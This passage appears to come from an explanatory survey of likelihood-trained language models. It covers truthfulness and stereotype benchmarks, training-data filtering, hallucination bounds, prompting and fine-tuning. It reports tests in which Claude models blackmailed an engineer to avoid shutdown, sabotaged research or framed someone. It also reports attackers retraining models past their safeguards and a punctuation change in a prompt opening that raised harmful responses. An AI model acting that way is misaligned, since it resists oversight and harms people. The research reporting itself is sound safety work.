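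The multiple-choice version compares the likelihoods a model assigns to fixed true and false answers, so the model can't give a vague answer. Larger models did worse here too. The 6-billion-parameter model in the GPT-Neo/J family scored 12% lower than the 125-million-parameter one. No model's likelihoods distinguished true answers from false ones significantly better than random guessing.

Lin and colleagues tested whether the models were imitating human mistakes or just struggling with odd questions. When they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better. Rewording the original questions made little difference. The decline also appeared in GPT-Neo/J, although they had selected difficult questions using only GPT-3. These checks support the explanation that the models had learned popular falsehoods from their training text. Two outside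 researchers disagreed with 6% to 7% of the reference answers, which is too few to account for the results.

Later results weaken the claim that larger models are less truthful. On the multiple-choice questions, the largest versions of three newer models did better than somewhat smaller ones. The first, InstructGPT, was trained on human feedback. The second, from Anthropic, was trained to behave as if it always had a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers. Without that extra training, Anthropic's model still became less truthful with size. The third, DeepMind's Gopher, was pretrained on text filtered more heavily for high-quality and scientific sources.

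So larger models do not always score lower. The decline appeared in models trained mainly to predict web text, and Gopher's result suggests that better text may be enough to reverse it. But scores rose slowly with size. Lin and colleagues calculated that if the trend continued in a straight line, an InstructGPT with 10²⁰ parameters would score 48%, compared with 95% for a human. They warned that three sizes per model are too few for a reliable forecast.

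All these models date from 2022 or earlier, so the results don't show whether larger base models in 2026 are less truthful than smaller ones. Scores from current assistants would not show this either, because those models have also been trained heavily on objectives other than likelihood.

### Stereotypes in paired sentences

*CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020) used a similar design to test for stereotypes. American crowdworkers wrote pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention. In one pair, one sentence describes a discovery as something "you wouldn't expect from a female astrophysicist", and the other replaces "female" with "male". After other workers checked the pairs, 1,508 remained, covering nine kinds of bias, including race, religion, age and disability. The result is the percentage of pairs in which the model scores the more stereotyped sentence higher.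 A model with no overall preference would get 50%.

A sentence about John may get a higher likelihood than the same sentence about Shaniqua just because John is the more common name, so Nangia and colleagues scored only the words that the two sentences share, given the name. They tested masked language models, which predict a hidden word from the words on both sides. The stereotypical sentence scored higher in 60.5% of pairs for BERT, 64.1% for RoBERTa and 67.0% for ALBERT.

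Nangia and colleagues knew of no practical way to calculate the same score for models that process text from left to right, as today's assistants do. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) instead compares the likelihoods of whole sentences on a revised set of pairs. It divides each sentence's log-likelihood by its length in bytes, the units computers use to store text. This keeps a name from counting for more just because the model splits it into several tokens, but a common name can still raise the score.

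Newer base models differ widely in how often they prefer stereotypes. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) reports that a Llama 3 model preferred the stereotype in 67.5% of pairs, OLMo-2-7B in 68.6%, and Qwen3-8B in 52.7%. These figures aren't strictly comparable with those from 2020 because the models work differently. Still, two of the three clearly preferred stereotypes, so newer pretraining hasn't removed the preference in general. Qwen3's score shows that a base model can have almost no overall preference.

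Even a score of 50% doesn't prove that a model is fair, because strong preferences in opposite directions would cancel out. A high score can mislead too. *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026) points out that a model may prefer "Boys are good at math" to "Girls are good at math" without linking boys to mathematics specifically. If it also prefers the sentence about boys when the attribute is swapped for an alternate, it may favour sentences about boys in general. On 17% to 30% of the stereotypes in one dataset, models preferred both an attribute and its alternate for the same group. The paper therefore recommends testing two pairs for each stereotype.

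CrowS-Pairs also compares sentences without testing whether either is desirable. In one pair, one sentence claims that people in trailer parks are alcoholics, and the other claims the same of people in mansions. An assistant shouldn't produce either. The test shows which sentence is more probable under the model, but not how often the model would write such sentences.

### When likelihood is a usable proxy

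The evidence so far comes mostly from open-ended writing and from questions chosen to expose mistakes. In *Language Model Decoding as Likelihood-Utility Alignment*, Josifoski, Peyrard and colleagues (2022) compared likelihood with utility, a measure of how good an output is for the task, across a wider range of tasks. They found one task on which likelihood worked well.

That task was information extraction, in which a model turns a passage into a list of facts. The training examples came from the same source as the test examples and showed the outputs users wanted. Most of the model's outputs matched the reference answer exactly and had a likelihood close to the reference's. Josifoski and colleagues conclude that likelihood is a strong predictor of utility when the data and the goal stay the same between training and use, which is consistent with the mathematics of the loss.

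Results were much worse when the data or the goal changed. In translation, where the model's training texts differed from the test texts, the correlation between likelihood and quality, measured by overlap with a human translation, was −0.56 with beam search. GPT-2 had learned to continue web text, but was tested on producing text that was not toxic. The correlations there lay between −0.10 and 0.10, so likelihood barely predicted this kind of harm.

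The negative figure for translation comes from comparing outputs for different sentences, some of which are harder to translate than others. When Josifoski and colleagues compared the five best candidates for the same sentence, likelihood and quality were positively correlated when the final translation was good. Likelihood can therefore help to choose between translations of one sentence even when it doesn't show which sentences the model has translated well.

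A prompt can bring a model's likely outputs closer to the desired ones. Josifoski and colleagues asked a model with 530 billion parameters whether statements about sports were plausible. It was right 39% of the time without examples, 57% with examples and 83% when the examples also showed the reasoning. The average log-likelihood of its answers rose as well. But among answers given with the same kind of prompt, the correlation between likelihood and correctness was never above 0.11, so likelihood was a poor way to find the wrong answers.

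Laban and colleagues found more support for likelihood as a predictor of quality when they tested models built to write quiz questions. Models that more often assigned a good question a higher likelihood than a flawed one also tended to write questions that teachers accepted. The rank correlation with the teachers' judgments was 0.78, compared with at most 0.65 for older automatic measures. But even the best model assigned the flawed question a higher likelihood in 27% of pairs.

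Likelihood is most useful when the training examples resemble the outputs that users want and the candidates answer the same prompt at about the same length. It can also help reject garbled text. It is a poor proxy when a common mistake or prejudice competes with a better answer, when the goal differs from the one in the training data, or when software searches for the highest possible score. Developers who want to rely on it should run the paired test on the errors that would matter most in use, because a good overall pass rate can hide failures on the few dangerous ones.

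## Finding and removing unwanted text in the training data

A developer who relies on likelihood can change which text it rewards by changing the training data. Korbak argues that the training objective departs from what people want because it rewards imitation, and the data contain text that people would prefer a model not to imitate. The most direct remedy for this data mismatch is to find the unwanted text and remove it before training.

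### Does the argument hold?

Minimizing the loss trains a model to imitate its data, but the imitation depends on context, so the model may predict insults in a forum argument but rarely in a cookbook. A page that appears a hundred times in the data has a hundred times the weight of a page that appears once, so a few bad pages can have a disproportionate effect if they are copied often.

Any large collection of web text contains unwanted text, but of very different kinds. Korbak names offensive language, private information, falsehoods and social bias, and Welleck's lecture adds buggy code. Offensive language includes insults, profanity and threats. Private information, such as addresses, passwords and social security numbers, is a risk because models sometimes repeat training text word for word. Falsehoods include claims that are true only in a limited context. Social bias arises because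 web text over-represents some viewpoints, depending on which pages crawlers collect, who writes online and what moderators leave in place.

Some kinds of unwanted text are much easier to find than others. A word list can catch many insults, and a pattern search can find a social security number. To recognise a false claim, software needs accurate information to check it against, and to recognise a bug it may have to run the code. Social bias may be invisible in any single document and appear only in the proportions across the whole dataset, so removing documents one at a time may not reduce it.

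The measured share of unwanted text depends heavily on the detector. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) searched a web corpus for terms related to biological weapons and found two or more in 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of a smaller set of midtraining documents. But a word such as "pathogen" also appears in vaccination leaflets. They then applied a trained classifier to the flagged midtraining documents. It marked only 4.96% of the whole midtraining set for removal, clearing almost half of the documents the word list had flagged.

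No word list can produce a similar figure for false claims. Mohri and Duchi (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, considered one especially damaging kind, false text that looks just like high-quality text. They did not find large amounts of it in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. However, they studied overall model performance, and a model can perform well overall while repeating a dangerous myth. A false claim's share of the whole corpus also matters less than its share of the documents on its subject. Bad advice about bleach could make up a millionth of a corpus and still be the most common answer there to a question about bleach.

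### How the loss changes when the data change

Suppose that 30% of the documents that answer some question give a harmful answer and the other 70% give a safe one. One model copies these proportions, while a better-behaved model gives the harmful answer only 5% of the time. Their losses on the original data are

copying model: −0.3 log 0.30 − 0.7 log 0.70 = 0.61 nats

better-behaved model: −0.3 log 0.05 − 0.7 log 0.95 = 0.93 nats

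As in the example of Canberra and Sydney, the better-behaved model scores worse. If a filter removes 90% of the harmful documents and mistakenly removes 5% of the safe ones, harmful answers make up 4.3% of the documents that remain.

| Probability of the harmful answer | Loss on the original data (nats) | Loss on the filtered data (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| 5% | 0.93 | 0.18 |

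The ranking reverses although the formula for the loss is the same. Filtering is attractive because the developer can keep an objective that is well understood and easy to compute, and change only what it rewards. But the filter has to be accurate. In this example, even if it never removed a safe document, it would have to catch 88% of the harmful ones to bring their share down to 5%. A model trained on the result would still give the harmful answer once in every twenty attempts.

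The starting share can also be worse than 30%. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) notes that imbalanced pretraining data can make false continuations more probable than correct ones, particularly when the correct facts are rare or writers express them inconsistently.

### How a filter works

The simplest filters use fixed rules. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes the ones used for a small German-first model for phones. The developers kept pages that a language detector labelled as German, then removed profanity and any lines or documents with little meaningful language. They also dropped every website on a public blocklist covering adult content, advertising, malware, phishing and fake news. Such rules take little compute, but they rely on a page's vocabulary or address, so they would miss a politely worded page that recommends mixing bleach with vinegar.

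Developers train a classifier to judge the content of a page. They first decide what to remove and collect examples of text that they do and don't want. The classifier learns from these examples to score any document, for instance by estimating the probability that it is harmful. The developers then choose a threshold and remove everything that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more harmful text but also discards more harmless text. They then train a new model from scratch on what remains, usually adding other documents to keep the total amount of text the same.

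Training from scratch is expensive, but removing knowledge from a finished model has proved difficult. O'Brien and colleagues report that attackers can consistently undo existing safeguards on downloadable models with at most a few hundred steps of further training.

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic built a filter for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers had no labelled documents, so they used a language model to write harmful and harmless ones. They then compared classifiers by F1 score, which combines the share of harmful documents a classifier catches with the share of documents it flags that are actually harmful. A perfect classifier scores 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model, scored 0.96 when they gave it written instructions, and a much smaller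 model they had trained for the task scored 0.94. They used the smaller model to filter the corpus because Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on all of it.

Chen and colleagues also tried having Claude 3.5 Sonnet check the documents that the small model had flagged. A language model trained on the resulting data did slightly better on a test of weapons-related knowledge than one trained on unfiltered data, although the filtering was meant to make it do worse. They suggest that real documents differ from the artificial ones they had used to compare the classifiers. A high score on test documents is therefore weak evidence that a filter works. The reliable test is to train one model on filtered data and another on unfiltered data, then compare them.

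One of the classifiers they tried uses likelihood. They trained a "canary" model on harmful documents and flagged any document to which it gave a much lower perplexity than an ordinary model did. Although a single likelihood can't measure harm, comparing the two models' likelihoods can show whether a document is more like ordinary training text or more like the documents that somebody chose as examples of harm.

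### How much knowledge filtering removes

Chen and colleagues tested their models on weapons-related multiple-choice questions, where random guessing gives 25%. Filtering the training data reduced accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% reduction because the model's advantage over guessing fell from 8.7 percentage points to 5.8. They found no significant loss on general knowledge, natural science, code, prose or mathematics, although the mathematics results were noisy. Even the unfiltered model did little better than guessing, so the test could not show how filtering would affect a highly capable model.

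O'Brien and colleagues had more text to remove. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, and continued until the unfiltered model answered 50% of a similar set of biology questions correctly. The filter that needed the least computation removed every document with two or more terms from the word list. A more selective filter sent flagged midtraining documents to the classifier. The filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training and took about a day and a half on 80 graphics processors. The filtered models did far worse on the biology questions but showed no measurable loss of unrelated abilities.

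They also tested whether someone who downloaded a filtered model could restore the missing knowledge. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after pretraining could withstand.

O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could still use dangerous information when it was supplied in the prompt, as a search tool might do. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a trained model's internal processing of harmful material, helped against this. But none of the defences they tested, alone or together, withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the information.

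Removing whole documents also wastes text, because one unwanted sentence can cause a long, useful page to be removed. It can miss unwanted text too. GPT-2 learned some basic French from phrases quoted in a few of its English training documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, give this example and test a finer method that removes individual tokens. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject because their models were too small to show dangerous abilities.

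To label the tokens, the researchers used a tool that breaks down a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, some of which activate on medical topics. They marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. This was too slow for the whole corpus, so they trained a small classifier to predict the labels. The classifier uses the text on both sides of a token because it needs that context to distinguish, for example, a biological virus from a computer virus.

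Rathi and Radford then tried two ways of removing the marked tokens. With loss masking, the model still reads the tokens, but training does not reward it for predicting them. Full removal also replaces them with a placeholder, so the model never sees them. The researchers trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. To predict medical text as well as the largest model with full removal, an ordinary model would have needed about 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both methods became more effective as the models grew.

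The largest models trained with token filtering scored close to chance on two medical exams. One answered an open-ended health question by writing that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Their biology scores fell slightly, but their scores in other subjects did not. When the two methods reduced medical knowledge equally, token filtering harmed biology knowledge less than document filtering did. An attacker needed 13 times as much medical text to restore the filtered knowledge as to reverse an established method for making a trained model forget.

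The main weakness is the quality of the labels. When Rathi and Radford deliberately added errors to them, even a small increase in the error rate made the filter much less effective. Lowering the threshold compensated for a poor classifier but also removed more harmless text, and only larger models could recover the lost abilities from what remained. They also warn that a very large model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses, and their experiments were too small to rule this out.

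All these experiments measure knowledge, mostly through multiple-choice questions and text prediction. They are good evidence that filtering can keep knowledge of a well-defined subject out of a model with few drawbacks. They don't show how much less help an expert, or a patient amateur with a search engine, could get from the filtered model.

### Removing knowledge and removing bad manners

Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data works by preventing the model from learning it. Rudeness is a different problem, because a model has to recognise an insult to avoid writing one or respond well when a user writes one.

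Rathi and Radford looked for the same difficulty in their medical experiment. They trained the finished models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones, then tested them on new questions of both kinds. The model with full token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and hardly ever refused ordinary ones. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

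They suggest that the token-filtered model had an easy task because it only had to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. That would not work for insults, because the model has seen most of their words in harmless sentences and only the combination is offensive. The filtered models could tell medical text from other text but did worse at separating neurology from infectious disease, which supports this explanation. A developer who removes a subject this way should expect the model to treat all text on that subject alike.

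Filtering is a problem when the same fact has good and bad uses. Knowing that bleach and vinegar give off chlorine gas when mixed protects someone cleaning a bath, but it could also help someone who wants to hurt people. A filter that removed everything about making poisonous gases might also remove the health department's warning, leaving the model with cleaning tips from people who don't know the danger. Rathi and Radford accept that such information is hard to filter well. They suggest, as one option, offering a filtered model to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users. Since filtering has most of its effect early in training, a developer could teach the missing material later without starting again.

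There is evidence that some toxic text is worth keeping. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of cleaned web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive content. The 4chan posts made up between 0% and 25% of the data. More 4chan text generally made the base models more toxic, as the imitation argument would suggest. But after the researchers applied a correction, the models trained with some 4chan text became less toxic than the others.

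The table compares a model trained only on the clean text with one trained on a mix containing 10% 4chan text. Scores from an automatic toxicity detector run from 0 to 100, and lower is better. Toxigen and Real Toxicity Prompts are two sets of prompts that models tend to continue offensively.

| Correction | Toxigen, clean data | Toxigen, 10% 4chan | Real Toxicity Prompts, clean data | Real Toxicity Prompts, 10% 4chan |
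|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Further training on good examples | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Training on preferences | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

Steering shifts a model's internal activity as it writes, in a direction associated with less toxic text. Li and colleagues think steering works better after training on 4chan because the model has formed a clearer concept of toxicity. A network has to represent more concepts than it can keep separate, so a concept that is rare in the data tends to overlap with unrelated ones. Steering against the rare concept then disturbs the others too. In a very small model trained on artificial sequences, the researchers found that the overlap fell as a rare sequence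 became more common. In the larger models, simple classifiers applied to the internal activity recognised toxic text slightly better after training on 4chan.

The comparison under strong steering overstates the 4chan model's advantage, because steering damaged that model's general ability to predict text more than the clean model's. Its loss rose to 3.23 nats, compared with 2.88 for the clean model. Medium steering gave the 4chan model a similar loss of 2.85 and a toxicity of 8.2 on Toxigen, still far below the clean model's 19.8. On Real Toxicity Prompts, however, its score was 14.3, slightly worse than the clean model's 13.3. The result for training on preferences is more convincing, because toxicity on Real Toxicity Prompts was less than half as high with 4chan text in the data, and the two models had almost the same loss.

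The experiment covers one kind of bad behaviour in small models, and the best share of toxic text varied between 10% and 15% depending on how the model was corrected. Li and colleagues say that developers should find the right amount by experiment, and that 25% is too much. Their results matter most to developers who will correct the model after pretraining, since anyone who uses or releases the base model without correction would have a more toxic model. There is also no reason to expect the same benefit from including instructions for weapons in the training data, where the aim is for the model not to have the knowledge at all.

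### Errors that no filter can remove

Even if a filter removed every false sentence from the training data, likelihood training could still produce a model that states falsehoods. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) open *Why Language Models Hallucinate* with an example. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. It is unlikely that the model was copying them from three false documents. Korbak lists copied falsehoods and invented facts together, but imitation of bad text explains only the copied ones.

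Kalai and colleagues explain the errors that language models invent by comparing writing with a simpler task, deciding whether a text is valid. Their proof assumes a set V of valid texts, a set E of plausible errors, and training data D that contain only texts from V. In their test, half the texts come from the training distribution and half are errors drawn at random from E. Any language model p can be used to classify these texts. A text is labeled valid if p gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and an error otherwise. The share of texts labeled wrongly is m.

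Let A be the set of texts that the model labels as valid. Since each half of the test contributes half of the mistakes,

2m = D(outside A) + (number of errors in A) / |E|

Each error in A has a probability above 1/|E| under the model. The model therefore writes errors from A with a total probability at least as large as the right-hand term. The other term, D(outside A), is the probability that a text from the data falls outside A. Write δ for the difference between this and the model's own probability of writing a text outside A. Such a text is either an error or a valid text, and the valid ones together have a probability of at most |V|/|E|, because none of them has more than 1/|E|. Putting these together gives

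model's error rate ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

For birthdays, |V|/|E| is small, since there are 364 wrong dates for every right one. Likelihood training keeps δ small too. If the model put too much or too little total probability on the texts in A, scaling all their probabilities up or down would lower its loss, and training would make that change. So a model that can't tell valid texts from errors will write errors, even though its training data contained none. In a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, co-author Santosh Vempala summarised the result as "if you can't distinguish valid from invalid, you will hallucinate".

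The expected error rate depends on the subject. Spelling follows patterns, so a model can learn to recognise a misspelling it has never seen, and m is low. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues prove that the error rate is at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. This share estimates how often a new example will concern something absent from that data, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. With a billion training examples, the proof's correction terms other than δ lower that figure by only about one percentage point.

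A model can avoid the bound by not fitting its data. A program makes no errors if it answers "I don't know" to everything, or if it looks up answers in a fixed list and declines all other questions, but both kinds of program predict ordinary text badly. Kalai and colleagues therefore conclude that such errors are inevitable only for base models, and that later training can reduce them. They argue that later training often fails to do so because most tests give no credit for admitting uncertainty. The version published in *Nature* in May 2026 is titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

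The proof builds on Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which had no prompts and no option of declining to answer. In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) use that earlier setting to ask whether a model could avoid errors by being badly calibrated, that is, by giving texts probabilities that don't match how often they occur. They conclude that this would not be enough, because errors depend on "innovation", the probability that a model writes statements that are not in its training data. A model that does this at all will very probably write some falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala's basic bound became weaker as the training data grew, so a large enough corpus might still have solved the problem. Das and Srivastava remove that dependence, so more data alone does not help as long as the model keeps writing new statements.

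Their result extends the original argument, but both assume that every statement outside the training data is equally likely to be true, so the model has no basis for ranking one above another. That assumption is reasonable for the birthdays of strangers, but a model that has learned arithmetic can add two numbers that nobody has added before. The theorems therefore apply much better to arbitrary facts than to reasoning.

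Researchers also disagree somewhat about how discouraging these results are. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) contrasts them with evidence that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions and can assess their own answers. It adds that these are properties of a model's internal probabilities, which a user doesn't see. When asked for a birthday, a model may spread its probability evenly over many dates, but software that picks one will still print it with no sign of uncertainty.

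A developer therefore has to know which kind of error a model is making. If the model recommends mixing bleach and vinegar because many web pages do, removing those pages should help. If it invents a birthday, there is no page to remove, and training has to reward it for saying that it doesn't know.

### What developers report in 2026

Rathi and Radford wrote in February 2026 that most leading laboratories include basic data filtering in their safety measures. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes such filtering for a downloadable model with 501 billion parameters in total. Reflection removed duplicate and near-duplicate text so that the model would be less likely to memorise it. It also removed sexual and other "not safe for work" content, along with sensitive personal information. After filtering, it trained the model further on when to refuse requests.

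Mohri and Duchi give developers a reason to limit filtering meant only to improve performance. They found that when computation is plentiful and text is scarce, larger models trained for longer gain less from filtering. They conclude that, with enough computation, no existing filter is likely to do better than training on unfiltered Common Crawl. A model that learns more from unfiltered text may also learn more about weapons, so their finding is consistent with the work on dangerous knowledge. But developers who filter for safety can't count on better performance to make up for the lost text.

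Other researchers have extended filtering to text about AI itself. Chen and colleagues propose removing papers that describe how a model could deceive its developers, and Rathi and Radford cite experiments in which Tice and others trained models on fewer stories about misbehaving AI. Reflection's plans are closer to the weapons filters; it says its future filtering will include detectors for individual harms.

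## Giving the model better text to imitate

Filtering changes what a model imitates by removing text. A developer can also add text, either before a question or in the training data, without changing the training objective. This is the strongest objection to new training signals, because a model trained on likelihood learns to produce whatever its context and data make probable. A developer who can make helpful text probable may not need a reward. Prompting takes the fewest resources because it needs no training. Fine-tuning on good answers takes more, and training on large numbers of specially written documents takes more still.

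### Prompts that make good answers probable

A base model's answer depends on what kind of page the question seems to come from. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the question about bleach and vinegar could appear on an expert's advice page, on a page of careless cleaning tips or in a list of questions. Expert pages give the right warning 95% of the time and bad advice otherwise. Tips pages give the warning 20% of the time and bad advice otherwise. A list continues with another question. Suppose also that several polite, accurate exchanges come before the question, and that such an opening is 100 times as common on expert pages as on the other two.

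| | Question alone | Question after the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of an expert page | 10% | 91.7% |
| Probability of a tips page | 40% | 3.7% |
| Probability of a list of questions | 50% | 4.6% |
| The model gives the warning | 17.5% | 87.9% |
| The model gives bad advice | 32.5% | 7.5% |
| The model asks another question | 50% | 4.6% |

The prompt multiplies the weight of expert pages by 100, and we then rescale the three probabilities to sum to one. The model itself has not changed. A better prompt could bring the probability of an expert page close to 100%, but the probability of bad advice would never fall below 5%, because the experts in this example make that mistake 5% of the time.

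Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, tried this at Anthropic on models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Their 4,600-word prompt consisted of 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. Two of the researchers wrote it before the team had any tests to aim for. The team then wrote about 200 comparisons between better and worse answers, most of them about helpfulness, honesty or harmlessness, and checked which answer scored higher under each model. The score for an answer a to a question q was log [p(a | q) / p(a)]. This compares the answer's probability after the question with its probability on its own, so a stock phrase doesn't score higher just because it is common.

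The prompt raised the scores, and it helped large models more than small ones. The models also made better choices about harm, even though none of the prompt's 14 conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request. Without the prompt, larger models wrote more toxic text, while with it they seemed to write less. The smaller models wrote worse computer code when the prompt came before the task, but the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters wrote better code.

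A long prompt takes up space in every conversation, so Askell and colleagues also trained models to behave without the prompt as they had behaved with it. They called this context distillation. If C is the prompt, p₀ the original model and X ordinary text, the loss is

KL(p₀(X | C) ‖ p(X))

Training a model on the prompt would have a different effect from giving it the prompt. A model given the numbers from 1 to 63 predicts 64 next, but a model trained on that list doesn't predict 64 at the start of a new text. Distillation kept most of the prompt's benefit, although people preferred the prompted model to the distilled one about 53% of the time.

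Askell and colleagues did not expect prompts to be enough. They worried that a prompt may only teach a model to imitate some blend of its training data. For example, an assistant that copies honest-sounding people might imply that it can book a flight, when an honest one would know that it can't.

Two years later, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, argued that a good prompt could replace much of post-training. They took answers that the chat version of Llama 2 had given to 1,000 requests and checked how the base model ranked each token, given the same preceding text. The base model ranked the chat model's token first in 77.7% of positions and in its top three in 92.2%. Most of the tokens that differed concerned style or caution, such as "However" and "sorry", and the differences were largest near the start of an answer. The researchers then wrote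 a prompt called URIAL, which contains instructions and three example answers. On their own tests, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B with this prompt matched or beat their post-trained versions.

The 77.7% figure makes post-training look less important than it is. At every position, the base model was given the chat model's earlier words, which acted as a prompt. The figure also weights every token equally, although one "sorry" can decide whether an answer refuses a dangerous request, and one "Always" can turn a warning about bleach into bad advice.

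In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested URIAL on more models. They used MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades answers to a question and a follow-up from 1 to 10.

| Model | Base model with URIAL: first answer | Follow-up | Model with post-training: first answer | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 6.61 | 7.37 | 7.03 |
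| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 5.09 | 8.96 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 5.04 | 8.96 | 9.03 |

The prompt worked nearly as well as post-training for Llama 2 but not for the stronger models. It did especially badly on follow-ups, partly because URIAL's examples contain only one question each. When Zhao and colleagues extended them to two questions, the follow-up score of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 5.31 to 6.44. Adding examples stopped helping after 10 to 30. The way software picks tokens also explains some of URIAL's success. With greedy decoding and a penalty on repetition, Mistral 7B scored 6.61 on first answers with no examples, compared with 7.00 with URIAL.

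More recent work shows how short an effective prompt can be. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) fixed only the first two tokens of a base model's response. When Olmo-3-7B had to begin with a full stop, two line breaks and the word "Okay", its accuracy on 500 mathematics problems rose from 42% to 78%. A version of the model trained with rewards for correct answers scored 75%. That training had raised the probability of this opening from 0.14 to 0.65.

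Wang and colleagues traced the effect to the training text. "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in Olmo's midtraining data. They replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a smaller midtraining set and trained the model again. When its responses opened with "Chicken", the retrained model's accuracy was 37.2%, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited set. On one factorisation problem, the model trained on the unedited set followed "Chicken" with an invented question about chicken nuggets.

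A prompt can therefore only draw on associations that the training data contain, and it may be hard to predict which ones. Wang and colleagues found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B. They also tested Olmo on 200 unsafe requests. With the opening that had helped with mathematics, the model gave a harmful response 0.2% of the time, but this rose to 42.4% when they dropped the full stop and line breaks and put a comma after "Okay". A developer who relies on a prompt for safety has to test its exact wording, including the punctuation.

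### Demonstrations of good answers

In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on prompts x paired with responses y that they want it to imitate. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) gives the loss as

loss = −Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Fine-tuning on demonstrations uses the pretraining loss but counts only the response tokens, so the best-scoring model gives each response, mistakes included, as often as the demonstrators did. Zhao and colleagues compared fine-tuning with prompting on the same small sets of examples. The two did about equally well on first answers when the examples were good, but fine-tuning did much better on follow-ups.

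Anthropic's experiments show how much the content of the demonstrations matters. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop a kind of misbehaviour seen in tests of Claude 4. Three tests put a model in charge of tasks at an invented company and give it a chance to reach its goal unethically. In one it can blackmail an engineer who plans to shut it down, in another it can sabotage research, and in the third it can frame somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22% of the time on average.

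The researchers had Claude generate tens of thousands of similar dilemmas, then kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well. Fine-tuning on these lowered the rate to 15%. Next, they generated responses with instructions about ethics in the prompt, then removed the instructions before training. These responses discussed why the unethical option was wrong, whereas many of the earlier ones had ignored that option.

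| Demonstrations | Tokens | Unethical choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Good behaviour with reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| Good behaviour with reasons, larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

In the advice dataset, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only has to give thoughtful advice. This dataset resembles the tests much less than the others do, yet it worked as well as the largest of them with 1/28 as much text. The model trained on it also did best on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests had lowered the test scores without improving behaviour on other measures. That can leave a developer worse off, because the tests no longer detect a problem that remains.

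Kutasov and colleagues conclude that models learn more from the reasons for good behaviour than from examples of it. The comparison is fairly strong, since the results were similar when every dataset had 8,000 transcripts, but the responses with reasons may have been better in other ways. Nearly all of the advice dataset's effect came from one step, in which Claude reread each response alongside the relevant part of its constitution (Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave) and rewrote the response. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

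A dataset can also teach the wrong behavior when each example in it is good. In Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, researchers wrote demonstrations to teach Gemini 3 Flash to ask for clarification when a request was unclear. Each demonstration was reasonable, but the model learned to ask for clarification even when the question was "What is 1+1?" This can happen because, if every demonstration of a certain kind contains a request for clarification, a model can raise their likelihood by always making one, without learning when it is needed. Mixing in ordinary chat data helped with problems of this type. The team also built a tool that analyzes many examples together and counts the patterns they share.

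*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes a more dangerous version, in which models fine-tuned on data that was acceptable in its original context gave discriminatory and unsafe answers. Checking each demonstration on its own is therefore not enough.

### Documents about how an AI should behave

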